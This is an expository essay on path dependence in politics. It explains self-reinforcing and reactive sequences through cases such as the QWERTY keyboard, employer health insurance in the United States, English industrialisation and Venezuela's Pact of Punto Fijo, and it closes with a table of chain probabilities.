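# Self-reinforcing and reactive sequences in path-dependent political change

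## What does it mean to call political change path dependent?

Political change is path dependent when later outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier events, and not only on present conditions. A small example is the side of the road on which most of continental Europe drives. For some years in the late eighteenth century, French carts and carriages kept to no settled side. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and many parts of Spain and Italy, as Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) recount in *The Study of Critical Junctures*. Napoleon's empire fell in 1815, but drivers in all of those countries still keep right because of the Paris rule and his conquests, a reason nobody could work out from their present roads, cars or governments.

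Claims of path dependence conflict with two assumptions that Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, finds in much of political science: that large outcomes have large causes, and that the order of events doesn't matter. If politics is often path dependent, countries that start out alike can end up very different, and a step that was optional when taken can become nearly irreversible.

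### Institutions, junctures and accidents

Most of this research is about institutions, the lasting rules and organisations that structure political life. Examples include parties, trade unions, systems of competing parties, public policies and whole political regimes. In ordinary times, institutions limit what politicians can do. A critical juncture is a fairly short period in which several institutional outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects.

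Capoccia and Kelemen describe a critical juncture as a fairly short period when people's decisions are much more likely to affect the eventual outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period need only be short relative to what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later. A juncture also belongs to a particular institution, so the years that remake a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged. It can also end with the old order back in place. In several European democracies between the world wars, breakdown was a real possibility, and decisions by governing elites helped to avert it. However, Collier and Munck (2022) report in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* that most scholars reserve the term for large, rapid, discontinuous change.

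A contingent event is one that the available theory could not have predicted from earlier conditions, though it may still have ordinary causes. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, goes back to the British engineer George Stephenson, who had worked with that width on the coal tramways of a few mines near Newcastle and kept using it. Puffert points out in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes now use the Newcastle width. Anyone trying to predict that from the technology and traffic of the 1820s would have had no reason to consider where one engineer had learned the trade.

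### From typewriters to politics

The idea took its modern form among economists in the 1980s. Until then, most of them had worked with negative feedback, in which a change sets off reactions that undo it. In Pierson's example, a sharp rise in the price of oil leads people to conserve, explore for more and turn to other sources of energy, which brings the price back down. Where all feedback is negative, accidents have no lasting effect, and an economist who knows a society's present resources and tastes can predict the outcome without knowing its history. Under positive feedback, a change has effects that push further in the same direction. Economists were most interested in increasing returns, a process in which an option's advantage over its rivals grows as more people choose it.

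David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, illustrated path dependence with the typewriter keyboard. The inventor Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming, and the Remington company largely finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that avoided the jamming problem soon appeared with more sensible keyboards. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and from the start it was a method for Remington's layout. Offices had reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, which gave more typists reason to learn that layout. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

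In the meantime, returning to an option that was once open had become harder, requiring more money, organisation and political effort. Lock-in occurs when reversal is so hard that change is very unlikely.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example. By Puffert's account, they showed that the trials in which a rival keyboard, the Dvorak, did much better were dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. This is a good reason to doubt that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it matters much less to whether early accidents determined which keyboard became standard, because an outcome can depend on history and still be about as good as the alternative.

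W. Brian Arthur, one of the economists behind the idea, imagined cars arriving on an island all at once, with drivers free to use either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the more reason others have to join them. Eventually some accident, perhaps a dog in the road or the position of a traffic light, puts one side far enough ahead that everybody else follows. Capoccia and Kelemen quote this example and object that, on real European roads, rulers often had much more influence on the standard than drivers did. On their view, political path dependence typically starts with decisions by powerful people, which an account based only on small accidents leaves out.

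Political scientists and sociologists already had part of the idea. According to Collier and Munck, Seymour Lipset and Stein Rokkan wrote about critical junctures and the "freezing" of their outcomes in 1967, and a year later Arthur Stinchcombe described how an outcome can keep reproducing itself. David and Arthur added increasing returns, which explained why past choices persist in a way precise enough to model. Douglass North, an economist, linked path dependence to institutions in 1990. Ten years later Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, partly because people who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage over others.

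### A broad meaning and a narrow one

As the term spread, it came to cover two different claims. *Three Temporalities* (Sewell 1990), a paper on how sociologists should think about time, makes the broad claim that events are path dependent when what happened earlier affects the possible outcomes of what happens later. Pierson borrows an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Suppose 40 per cent of a group's potential members belong to its organisation. That figure means something different if membership has fallen from 100 per cent than if it has risen from 10.

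Sewell's own illustration, which draws on research by Mark Traugott, is Paris in 1848. After the February revolution, the new government took in unemployed workers through a relief scheme called the National Workshops and a militia called the Mobile Guard. The two recruited from virtually the same occupations, but in June members of the Workshops formed the core of an armed revolt and the Guard put it down. The difference between them was their history since February. The guardsmen had been angry about a long delay in getting their uniforms, but the authorities settled the matter well before June. If the revolt had come sooner, the guardsmen might not have marched against fellow workers. In the Workshops, the director, Émile Thomas, had built up a corps of squad and brigade leaders who kept the men moderate. When the government dismissed Thomas and moved to close the scheme, the same leaders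 took their squads into the streets.

Timing mattered a great deal here, but no one was growing steadily more attached to an early choice. Pierson observes that a path can matter because it provokes a reaction in another direction.

The political scientist Margaret Levi defined the term more narrowly, and Pierson quotes and adopts her definition. It applies only where reversing an early choice has become very costly for the country or region that made it. Levi compares the process to climbing a tree. A climber can turn round or scramble across to another branch, but tends to stay on the one where the climb began. *Path dependency and contingency* gives the example of the Interstate highway programme, which favoured cars over rail in the 1950s. A financially viable passenger railway is now difficult to create in the United States. In cases like this, money, expertise and powerful interests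 have gathered around the chosen option, and reversing it means overcoming all of them.

Every case that fits Levi's definition also fits Sewell's, but many cases fit only Sewell's. Pierson thinks the broad usage often came to mean little more than "history matters", so he prefers to keep the term for the narrow meaning and give other kinds of sequence their own names. Other scholars keep the broad term and distinguish types within it, and the disagreement has never been fully settled.

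### Mahoney's three requirements

The sociologist Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, took the sorting approach, with a definition that asks for more than Sewell's and admits more than Levi's. Every path-dependent sequence, for Mahoney, must have three features:

- The outcome is highly sensitive to events that take place early in the sequence.
- Those early events are contingent, so that neither prior events nor initial conditions explain them.
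- Once they have happened, the sequence follows a fairly deterministic course. Mahoney speaks of "inertia": a process that has begun to move towards an outcome tends to go on moving towards it.

Requiring a contingent start excludes many cases. If a good theory could predict a country's revolution from its class structure, the revolution would not begin a path-dependent sequence in Mahoney's sense, however long its effects lasted, because the class structure would explain them. Many scholars find this requirement too strict. As Collier and Munck report, they hold that earlier conditions often strongly shape critical junctures and that researchers should determine the degree of contingency case by case. The requirement is also hard to apply because, as Capoccia and Kelemen note, what counts as contingent depends on the theory one starts from, so two careful researchers could disagree about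 whether the same case qualifies.

Mahoney distinguishes two kinds of path-dependent sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely. The American highways look like one, since an institutional pattern formed and then reproduced itself for decades. A reactive sequence is a chain of causally linked events, each a response to the one before and often in a new direction. In Paris in 1848, for example, the closing of the Workshops led to the revolt, which led to its suppression.

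### Will it last?

When people call a political change durable, they can easily leave unclear whether they mean the first arrangement, the direction of change or the later legacy. These often last for different lengths of time.

The first arrangement is whatever somebody set up, such as a law, an office, an agency or an alliance. Its survival is the easiest of the three to check, because arrangements usually have an end date. The National Workshops, for example, lasted about four months.

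Change can continue in the same direction after the original arrangement has gone. A parliament may repeal a road-building act and replace it with a more generous one, which strengthens the movement towards roads. A law can also stay on the books for decades while governments underfund it and each new measure moves policy in the opposite direction.

The legacy is what persists because the arrangement once existed. For Collier and Munck, this persistence distinguishes a critical juncture, whose effect lasts through its own mechanisms after the initial cause has stopped operating. Central America is a standard case. Mahoney's *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado* (2011) traces the region's very different twentieth-century regimes to the land and state-building reforms that political leaders pursued in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Those regimes were military-authoritarian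 in Guatemala and El Salvador, progressive and democratic in Costa Rica, and an older style of authoritarian in Honduras and Nicaragua. On this account, the reforms explain regimes that took shape well after the reforms had ended.

Napoleon's conquests show that a political change can leave a lasting legacy even when the arrangement it created and the direction it set do not last. The arrangement, French rule over the Netherlands, ended within a few years. The direction of change, towards a Europe under French control, was reversed. The legacy includes the side of the road on which the Dutch still drive. Reactive sequences are especially likely to produce this pattern, because the arrangement itself provokes the responses that destroy it, and its legacy may be nothing its founders wanted. Researchers who counted only surviving laws and offices would record such a change as a failure and miss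 most of its effects.

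## How does a self-reinforcing sequence work?

Any self-reinforcing sequence needs a mechanism that keeps it going, either by making the next step in the same direction more attractive or by making it harder to turn back. Dutch drivers, for example, keep right today because other Dutch drivers do.

### Four sources of increasing returns

Arthur found four features of a technology and its surroundings that can produce increasing returns. Pierson argues that these features are common in politics too. A new tax can illustrate all four.

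The first year of a tax costs the most because the government has to write the rules and hire and train inspectors. Another year of the same tax costs much less than the first year of a different one. Arthur calls this the effect of large set-up costs. Through learning effects, the tax also brings in more money for the same effort, as inspectors find out where people hide income and accountants get used to the forms.

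Coordination effects arise when a choice becomes more useful to one person because others have made it too. An email account, for example, is of little use until other people have one. With the tax, employers, banks and software firms all organise their records around the same categories, which makes it easier for them to deal with one another. The last source is adaptive expectations. People act on their guesses about what others will choose and so help those guesses come true. Firms that expect the next government to repeal the tax won't bother to reorganise their accounts, which will make repeal easy. If they expect the tax to stay, they will adapt to it, and repeal will become a nuisance for everyone.

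Pierson thinks it is misleading to describe all this as sunk costs. To an economist, a sunk cost is money that can't be recovered and so should not affect the next decision. The tax inspectors' training does matter to that decision, because trained inspectors go on collecting money every year. A rival tax might be better in the long run and still not be adopted, because it would need a large new investment before it collected anything.

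Douglass North applied all four sources to institutions, and added that institutions reinforce one another. People and organisations adapt to what the existing rules reward. North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. He used this to explain why poor countries have not copied the institutions of rich ones and caught up, as standard economic theory suggests they should.

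### Why politics is prone to them

Pierson thinks four features of politics make increasing returns especially common there. The most basic is that people usually have to act together. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job alone, but a citizen who wants a different law needs many others to want it too. If they succeed, the law will also benefit those who stayed at home, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. That makes a new party or interest group hard to start, and most people will join only if they expect others to. Politics also tends to reward only the winner. Pierson mentions the Mensheviks, the Russian socialists who lost out to Lenin's Bolsheviks in 1917, to show how badly coming second can turn out. People therefore tend to back the organisation they think others will back, which gives established organisations a large advantage.

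Pierson supports this with political scientist Theda Skocpol's research on mass-membership associations in the United States. Skocpol identified and tracked every voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the American population, or half that share if it admitted only men or only women. She found 58 since the 1830s. When she published the results in 1999, 26 were still above the threshold, and 16 of those had reached it by the 1940s. Of the 40 groups founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. Pierson adds that these counts understate how long the organisations lasted, because a group that falls below 1 per cent of Americans can still be very large.

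The counts are good evidence that big associations last, but they can't show why. Members may stay because the group is already large and well known, which would be self-reinforcement, or because the faith or occupation that brought them in is still there, in which case the group's size might make no difference. The sample also includes only associations that had already succeeded, so the counts can't show whether an early lead separated them from the many that never reached 1 per cent.

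If nothing reinforced these groups, each might have the same chance of dropping below the threshold every year, however old or large it was. At a little under 1.4 per cent a year, about half would last fifty years and about a quarter would last a hundred. Skocpol's figures for the older groups are 19 out of 40 and 10 out of 40. The comparison is rough, because the groups crossed the threshold at different dates, but survival on this scale doesn't require feedback. A better test would be whether a group's risk of decline fell as it grew, though a researcher would still have to check that the weaker groups had not simply dropped out first.

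A second feature of politics is its density of institutions. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a dissatisfied taxpayer usually has to deal with the same tax office. People who can't leave tend to adapt. They train for the jobs that the existing rules create, get to know the officials who apply them, and come to see themselves as members of groups that a programme serves. These adaptations make the rules harder to reverse. Pierson includes ordinary public policies as well as constitutions among these institutions. Policies are easier to change than constitutions, but most last a long time, and they shape what people want from government.

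Political authority is a source of feedback that is not on Arthur's list. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules that determine who holds authority next. A party that narrowly wins one election can rewrite the voting rules before the next, so a small difference in power can become a large one. Pierson draws on work by John Gaventa, who found that such gaps can grow over long periods until the weaker side stops resisting. The stronger side then rarely needs to use its power openly, and an observer who saw only this stage might mistake the lack of open conflict for consent.

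Politics is also hard to understand. A company can learn from its sales that a product is bad, but a government has no comparable measure of whether its schools policy is working. Results take years to appear and have many causes. People therefore rely on mental maps, simplified pictures of how politics works, and tend to accept information that fits the map and discard the rest. Sharing a map with others also makes it socially harder to give up. Pierson notes that marketers understand the value of reaching people early. An executive working for America's National Football League wanted to put a football in children's hands by the age of six, before anyone could give them a basketball.

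### Why don't people correct the mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis, the economists who disputed the typewriter keyboard story, also objected more generally that if a society is stuck with a worse option, somebody could profit by replacing it, so it is unclear why nobody does. Ebbinghaus (2005), in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?*, describes their three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early accident has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off, as when a country settles on one side of the road. In the second, the outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people chose the worse option even though they had the information to choose better.

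Only the third degree contradicts standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. An investor who expects a better product to win eventually can cover its losses until it does, and a patent lets the inventor collect the gains. Pierson gives the example of Amazon, which investors might back for its long-term prospects even if it performed poorly in the short term.

Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit where firms are choosing between products, but thinks it leaves most of path dependence intact. An error that nobody could have foreseen can still explain why a country ended up where it did. Even in markets, investors correct errors only when they can collect the benefits, and many benefits go to others. For example, when a software company moves to a town full of software companies, much of the gain goes to its new neighbours. Nobody can patent a good court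 system or raise venture capital to build one, although investors depend on courts that work. Ebbinghaus adds that many people can each make a sensible choice and still produce a result that is bad for all of them.

Pierson argues that mistakes are even harder to correct in politics than in markets, partly because competition and learning are weaker. A badly run ministry has no competitor to take over its customers, and officials often can't tell which part of a failing policy is to blame because politics is so hard to understand.

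Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser pressed David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term financing of Social Security, the public pension system. Stockman didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A government that leaves an established path usually spends money and loses votes straight away, while the benefits arrive under a later government.

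The third reason is that the rules favour the status quo. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who points out that the designers of a government agency expect their opponents to take office eventually. They therefore write rules that are hard to undo, even if those rules also limit the designers' own choices. Leaders sometimes limit their own power for a direct benefit. A monarch who lets parliament control taxation gives subjects more confidence that the crown won't seize their wealth, and the economy may grow faster as a result.

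This bias is a better explanation of why institutions last than of why they become more entrenched. An amendment to the American constitution is no harder to repeal in its fiftieth year than in its first, unless organisations and habits have grown up around it. The survival of a law that is legally hard to repeal is therefore not enough to show a self-reinforcing sequence.

### Four explanations of why institutions persist

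Arthur's sources of self-reinforcement mostly concern what people gain by sticking with an option. Mahoney treats such gains as one of four explanations for why an institution reproduces itself. Each explanation involves its own feedback loop, and a different kind of event can break each loop.

In a utilitarian explanation, people keep an institution because replacing it would cost more than they would gain, and that cost rises as they adapt to the institution. Ebbinghaus gives the example of Silicon Valley, where the first software companies happened to start near Stanford University. As more arrived, the area became better for software companies, which attracted still more. The reinforcement stops when the costs and benefits change, as they might if the valley became too crowded or another region paid companies to move there.

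Governments can also break such a loop by making everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which individual businesses would have found very difficult to organise among themselves. Pierson regards it as an easy case because switching was a fairly small burden for each user and the main problem was getting everybody to switch together. Even so, British road signs still give distances in miles.

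A functional explanation focuses on what an institution does for a larger system. Germany's dual training system, in which apprentices learn partly at a firm and partly at a vocational school, supplies the skilled workers that German manufacturers of high-quality goods need. These workers make it easier for the manufacturers to keep making such goods, which maintains the demand for apprentices. The training system and this kind of manufacturing therefore support each other, and a shock that changes what either needs can damage both. Firms train apprentices voluntarily, and Ebbinghaus warns that if outside pressures erode the system, the skills of the German workforce could change for a long time. Pierson and Ebbinghaus both warn against assuming that somebody created an institution for the purpose it now serves.

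A power-based explanation can account for an institution that isn't useful to most people, or that most people dislike. The institution benefits some group, which uses its advantage to defend or extend the institution and so gains further advantage. Germany once gave white-collar employees their own pension insurance. According to Ebbinghaus, this helped maintain the status difference between them and manual workers for a century, and encouraged them to form separate trade unions. Those unions then had an interest in protecting the separate scheme.

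A self-reinforcing sequence breaks when the group it favours loses strength or that group's rivals gain it. In the Netherlands, for example, unions and employers had long helped run the social insurance schemes. Falling union membership and government changes to how the schemes were run made them easier to reform.

In the legitimation explanation, people maintain an institution because they think it is proper, and the next generation learns what is proper partly from its continued existence. Mahoney's example comes from *Belated Feudalism*, a 1991 book on American labour law by the political scientist Karen Orren. The law of master and servant came to America from England, where it had medieval roots. A worker who left before the end of an agreed term could lose the wages already earned, and an employer could sue an outsider who lured a worker away. American judges went on applying these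 rules long after the country had become an industrial democracy. In Orren's account, they did so mainly because they believed the rules were right, not because they were serving employers. Each ruling became a precedent, and judges learned from the precedents what was lawful and proper.

According to Mahoney, a legitimation loop breaks when beliefs change. The master-and-servant rules lost their hold in the 1930s. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. Some judges had certainly changed their minds, but they had done so after decades of strikes and under a president who had just won re-election by a landslide. It is hard to say how much of the break was due to belief and how much to power.

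Because of overlaps like this, some scholars want fewer categories. *Showing the path to path dependence* (Sarigil, 2015) argues that the power-based explanation is really a version of the utilitarian one, since the powerful support an institution because they benefit from it, and treats the functional explanation the same way. This is true of the powerful, but it leaves out everyone else. Keeping the power-based and utilitarian explanations separate is useful in practice because, in the power-based case, an institution can survive even when most people would gain from changing it, and a reformer who offered them a better plan would fail without also weakening the group that blocks it.

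Sarigil also proposes adding habit to the list. All four existing explanations assume that people act for reasons, whether of interest or of principle. But many routines continue because nobody thinks about them. Dutch drivers, for example, probably keep right without weighing the costs and benefits.

Loops can also break without any outside shock. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A theory of endogenous institutional change*, point out that the behaviour an institution encourages can gradually undermine it, until it collapses under a pressure it would once have survived. Others find that institutions stay in place while their purpose changes. American employers, for example, once imposed detailed job classifications to control their workers. Unions couldn't get rid of the system, so they added their own rules to it and eventually defended it against the employers. By 2010 Mahoney was putting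 more weight on such gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen cite research suggesting that lock-in is rare, which raises the possibility that most institutions are always slowly changing.

### How Americans came to get health insurance from employers

Several loops can operate at once, as they did in American health insurance. The political scientist Jacob Hacker traced this history, which Page (2006) retells. In the 1930s, Roosevelt's New Deal gave Americans public pensions but no national health insurance. During the Second World War, the government limited wages but not benefits, so some employers who were short of workers began to offer health insurance to attract them. Unions then pressed for it, workers came to expect it, and more employers provided it. Meanwhile, the health-care system developed to suit firms buying for their whole workforce rather than people buying for themselves.

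Nobody studying American health policy in 1935 could have predicted this outcome, since it depended on a wartime pay rule that had nothing to do with medicine. Employer insurance then became a better choice as more people had it, which looks like increasing returns. Page thinks this is too simple and separates increasing returns from self-reinforcement, in which a choice puts in place forces or institutions that help to sustain it. On Page's definitions, a society can stay on its path without any increasing returns, because constraints and externalities (effects of a decision on people who had no part in making it) can also keep it there.

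Page finds externalities throughout Hacker's history of employer health insurance. The wage limits kept every business from competing on pay. As the health-care system adapted to firms, employer plans got better and individual plans got worse. Employer insurance gained its advantage partly because the alternatives were getting worse, which an explanation based only on its growing benefits would miss.

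Page is right about this, although the wage limits can't explain the whole course of events. The government lifted them soon after the war, but employer insurance kept spreading because unions, insurers and hospitals had adapted to it and continued to support it. The sequence was self-reinforcing partly because the chosen option improved and partly because the alternatives weakened.

The difference matters to reformers. If employer insurance had lasted only because it kept getting better, a reformer would have to offer something better still. If much of its lead comes from the weakness of individual insurance, improving individual insurance would reduce that lead without changing any employer's plan. The reformer would still have to persuade millions of workers who had insurance through their jobs and were afraid of losing it.

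## How does a reactive sequence work?

In a reactive sequence, a response matters because it creates a new situation to which somebody else responds, often by doing something quite different. The last event may have little in common with the first except that the first led to it. By contrast, when American employers responded to wartime wage limits by offering health insurance, the response mattered because it lasted.

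Mahoney requires a contingent start, sometimes called a breakpoint, for these chains too. Each later event must also follow closely from the one before, or there would be no reason to think that the first event had much to do with the last.

### What connects one event to the next?

One event can precede another without causing it. Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in London in February 1848, four months before the June revolt in Paris. The French government moved to close the National Workshops days before the revolt. Both events preceded the revolt, but hardly anyone in Paris had read the *Manifesto*, and the revolt would almost certainly have happened without it.

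*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats an earlier event as a cause of a later one only if a researcher can state the connection in terms of necessary or sufficient conditions. An event is necessary if the later one would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it was enough to bring the later one about. The closing of the Workshops was probably necessary for the revolt, but it was not sufficient by itself, since governments often close relief schemes without causing an uprising. In Paris the men were already organised in squads, and their leaders had just turned against the government.

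Many links in history involve what *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* calls an INUS cause, one of five types of cause it distinguishes. An INUS cause is an indispensable part of a combination of conditions that is enough to produce the result, although a different combination could also have produced it. Closing the Workshops, together with the squads and their angry leaders, was enough for a revolt in June, but some other quarrel might have started one in August.

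What a reactive sequence can explain depends on whether each event was necessary or sufficient for the next. If every link is necessary, the last event could not have happened without the first, but it may still have been very unlikely even after the first. If every link is sufficient, the first event guarantees the last, although the last might also have come about another way. Mahoney's claim that path-dependent sequences are relatively deterministic requires links that are at least nearly sufficient, meaning that each event makes the next very likely. A historian who shows only that each step was necessary has explained how the outcome became possible, but not why it was likely.

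### From flooded mines to railways

In a reactive sequence, opponents often respond to a change by trying to undo it, but people also respond by solving a problem it has created or using an opportunity it has opened, and these responses can carry the change further. Mahoney illustrates reactive sequences with the sociologist Jack Goldstone's account of English industrialisation, in which nobody is trying to reverse a change.

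England was cold and damp and had limited forests, so from the sixteenth century people heated their homes with coal, which lay in thick seams near the surface. According to Goldstone (1998) in *The Problem of the “Early Modern” World*, miners used up the surface coal and dug deeper, and groundwater flooded the shafts. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump the water out. It was bulky and burned so much fuel that it would have been useless almost anywhere except at the mouth of a coal mine. The Dutch also had a lot of water to pump, but windmills were adequate for them.

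The pump made deep mines workable, which created the problem of moving coal along the tunnels to the shaft. Miners laid short tracks and ran carts along them, which would have been far too expensive in most other places. James Watt then improved the engine by adding a condenser and boring the cylinders precisely with equipment developed for making cannon. Deep mining made coal cheaper, and cheap coal made iron cheaper. Goldstone quotes the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimate that making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland, which is why people had used iron so sparingly. Cheap iron, cheap coal and better engines made it possible to build railways and iron ships, which carried factory goods to distant buyers.

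Newcomen wanted a dry mine, and the miners who laid rails wanted to move coal a few hundred yards. None of them had to intend to create an industrial country, or even know about the other steps. Each response also differed in kind from the one before it, so this part of the sequence is not a case of increasing returns. Later, some of the steps began to reinforce one another, because cheaper coal made engines more useful and better engines made coal cheaper.

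Goldstone believes that industrialisation also needed a conjuncture, the meeting of two or more separate sequences of events at one moment. The engine was one of three things that had to come together. The second was England's deep coal, which was plentiful and close to the sea and to navigable rivers. Moving heavy goods a dozen miles over land often cost more than moving them a hundred miles by water. The third was the political result of the revolution of 1688–89, which had left England with religious toleration and a permanent role for Parliament. Neither the church nor the old elites could easily stop people from trying new kinds of business.

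China had plenty of coal too, and its iron industry had used it on a large scale in the eleventh century. But the coalfields were in the north and far inland, and the commercial centres had since moved south and east. A historian could explain the position of China's coal, the position of England's coal and the outcome of England's revolution, each from its own past, but those explanations would not account for why an open society, a flooded mine and a workable pump occurred in the same country at the same time. An outcome can therefore be contingent even though every event that led to it had ordinary causes.

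Goldstone calls it "perhaps one-in-a-million", which can't be a real estimate, because there is no other first industrial revolution to compare it with. Some links in the chain were also much stronger than others. Miners were almost certain to exhaust the shallow coal eventually, and deeper shafts were almost certain to flood. It was much less certain that somebody would invent a steam engine to remove the water, since horses and waterwheels already drove pumps in many mines. Most of the doubt about whether the chain had to end in railways comes from that step.

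### Countermoves in Venezuela

Countermoves, responses that oppose the step that provoked them, are common in politics because the people who lose from a change usually still have money, weapons or followers. Collier and Collier, in *Shaping the political arena* (1991), compared eight Latin American countries during what they call labour incorporation, the period when each state made its first sustained attempt to support and shape an organised labour movement. Roberts (2017), reflecting on their work in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, writes that incorporation tended to move politics to the left before conservatives pulled it back. In Venezuela, the sequence continued after the conservative countermove.

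General Juan Vicente Gómez ruled Venezuela for twenty-seven years, until December 1935. The next two presidents, Eleazar López Contreras and Isaías Medina Angarita, were also generals. They allowed more political activity, but Congress still chose the president. In 1945 Medina wanted the post to go to Diógenes Escalante, the ambassador in Washington. Rómulo Betancourt's reformist party, Acción Democrática (AD), agreed to support Escalante, who was expected to introduce direct elections. Meanwhile, a group of younger officers unhappy about pay and promotion had begun planning a coup and approached AD.

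Then Escalante had a mental breakdown and withdrew. Medina turned to a minister whom AD would not accept, and on 18 October 1945 AD and the officers overthrew the government together. The coup was a conjuncture of discontent in the barracks and bargaining over the succession. The two had developed separately and came together because Escalante fell ill, which no theory of Venezuelan politics could have predicted.

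AD governed for the next three years. It gave the vote to all adults, including women and people who could not read, and won roughly three-quarters of the vote. The government recognised hundreds of new unions, most of them friendly to AD, and supported a national union confederation. It passed a land reform law and issued a decree on school examinations that many Catholics saw as an attack on church schools. In December 1947 the novelist Rómulo Gallegos, AD's candidate, won the presidency. The following November the officers demanded, among other things, that Gallegos bring the Christian democratic party, COPEI, into the cabinet. He refused, and on 24 November 1948 they took power.

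The reaction delay, the time between a political change and the first effective countermove against it, was just over three years. Some of the officers who led the countermove, including Marcos Pérez Jiménez, had helped bring AD to power.

*The Heyday of Radical Populism in Venezuela and Its Reappearance* argues that AD's policies were too modest to explain how fierce the conservative reaction was. The size of AD's majorities may be a better explanation. Conservatives could have tolerated a land reform if they had expected to win an election within a few years, but AD had three-quarters of the vote and the support of most unions, so they had little reason to wait.

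The new regime banned AD and dissolved the union confederation. Pérez Jiménez became its dominant figure, disregarded the result of an election in 1952, and persecuted other parties too. This gave AD's old rivals a reason to work with it. AD's leaders, for their part, had concluded from 1948 that governing alone had cost them power. In January 1958 a general strike and a revolt in the armed forces drove Pérez Jiménez out of the country. On 31 October AD, COPEI and a third party, Unión Republicana Democrática, signed the Pact of Punto Fijo, promising to respect the result of the coming election and to share cabinet posts. Betancourt won and brought both rival parties into the government.

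The arrangement of 1945, in which a single dominant party governed with union support, did not return. Reform went backward for ten years and then resumed in a milder form. Every adult could vote again, the union confederation revived, and Venezuela passed another land reform law in 1960. The legacy was a system of bargaining between parties, in which AD and COPEI mostly took turns in power until the 1990s.

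The bargain had drawbacks. Karl argues in *Petroleum and Political Pacts* that pacts have a built-in conservative bias because they turn whatever the parties have agreed into a new status quo. Venezuela's political arrangements stayed the same while its economy changed quickly, and for a while governments used oil revenue to ease the strain. According to Coppedge in *Venezuela*, informal arrangements kept the country stable for decades, but corruption and inefficiency grew worse. That stability ended once the economy began to decline in 1979 and the abuses became widely known.

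A chain like this one can look neater than the history behind it. *Venezuelan Revisionist Political History, 1908–1958* describes how historians with strong party loyalties came to treat the changes of government in 1936, 1945, 1948 and 1958 as the moments that decided the country's destiny. Gradual developments get less attention in these accounts because they have no date. The pact may have lasted because the parties remembered 1948 or, as Karl's point about oil suggests, because there was enough oil money to keep all of them satisfied. We can't tell from the order of events alone which mattered more.

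A similar coup in Argentina had a different result. In 1955 officers overthrew Juan Perón, whose movement was based in the unions. The governments of the next eighteen years tried and failed to eliminate his support or win it over, and no lasting bargain like Venezuela's emerged. Cavarozzi's *Unions and Politics in Argentina, 1955-1962* treats Peronism as an essential part of the politics of those years, disputing the usual view that it was a burden inherited from the past. Either way, a coup against a party with union support was not sufficient to produce a power-sharing pact.

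### The countermove that ended the pact

The party system that came out of Punto Fijo ended in another reactive sequence, this time with pressure from the left. In 1989 President Carlos Andrés Pérez, of AD, introduced abrupt market reforms. Riots broke out across the country that February. Two coup attempts followed in 1992, the first led by an officer named Hugo Chávez. Congress removed Pérez in 1993, and Chávez won the presidency in 1998.

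Most Latin American countries adopted market reforms at about this time, and Roberts found that the reaction depended on who introduced them. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives led the reforms and a large left-wing party opposed them. Voters who disliked the reforms could vote for that party, and the left-wing parties eventually won elections and governed moderately. In Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina, populist or centre-left parties introduced the reforms, although they had traditionally attracted the voters most likely to object. People turned to mass protest and new movements, and the old party systems wholly or partly broke down.

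Roberts compared seven countries and sorted them already knowing the reactions, so the comparison is better evidence of how the reactions differed than of how well anyone could have forecast them. In a first draft, Roberts had attributed the differences between countries to conditions that predated the reforms, such as the type of party system. Once the reactions had unfolded, that explanation looked weaker, and the positions parties took during the reforms looked decisive. In the early 1990s, a reaction against market reform was fairly predictable, but it was much harder to foresee whether it would elect an established party or destroy the party system.

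### How likely is the last event?

If path-dependent sequences are relatively deterministic, the first event should make the last one likely. The Venezuelan chain can test this. On one way of counting, it has six links between Escalante's breakdown and the pact:

1. AD joins the officers' coup.
2. AD wins overwhelming majorities and governs alone.
3. The officers overthrow it.
4. The dictatorship turns on the other parties too.
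5. Its opponents unite and drive out Pérez Jiménez.
6. The parties agree to share power.

Suppose each event, once the previous ones have happened, has an 80 per cent chance of leading to the next, which most historians would call a strong link. The chance that all six links hold, from the breakdown to the pact, is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. If each link is 95 per cent likely, the chance is about 0.74. A longer chain needs more certain links to have the same overall chance.

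| Chance of each link | 3 links | 6 links | 12 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

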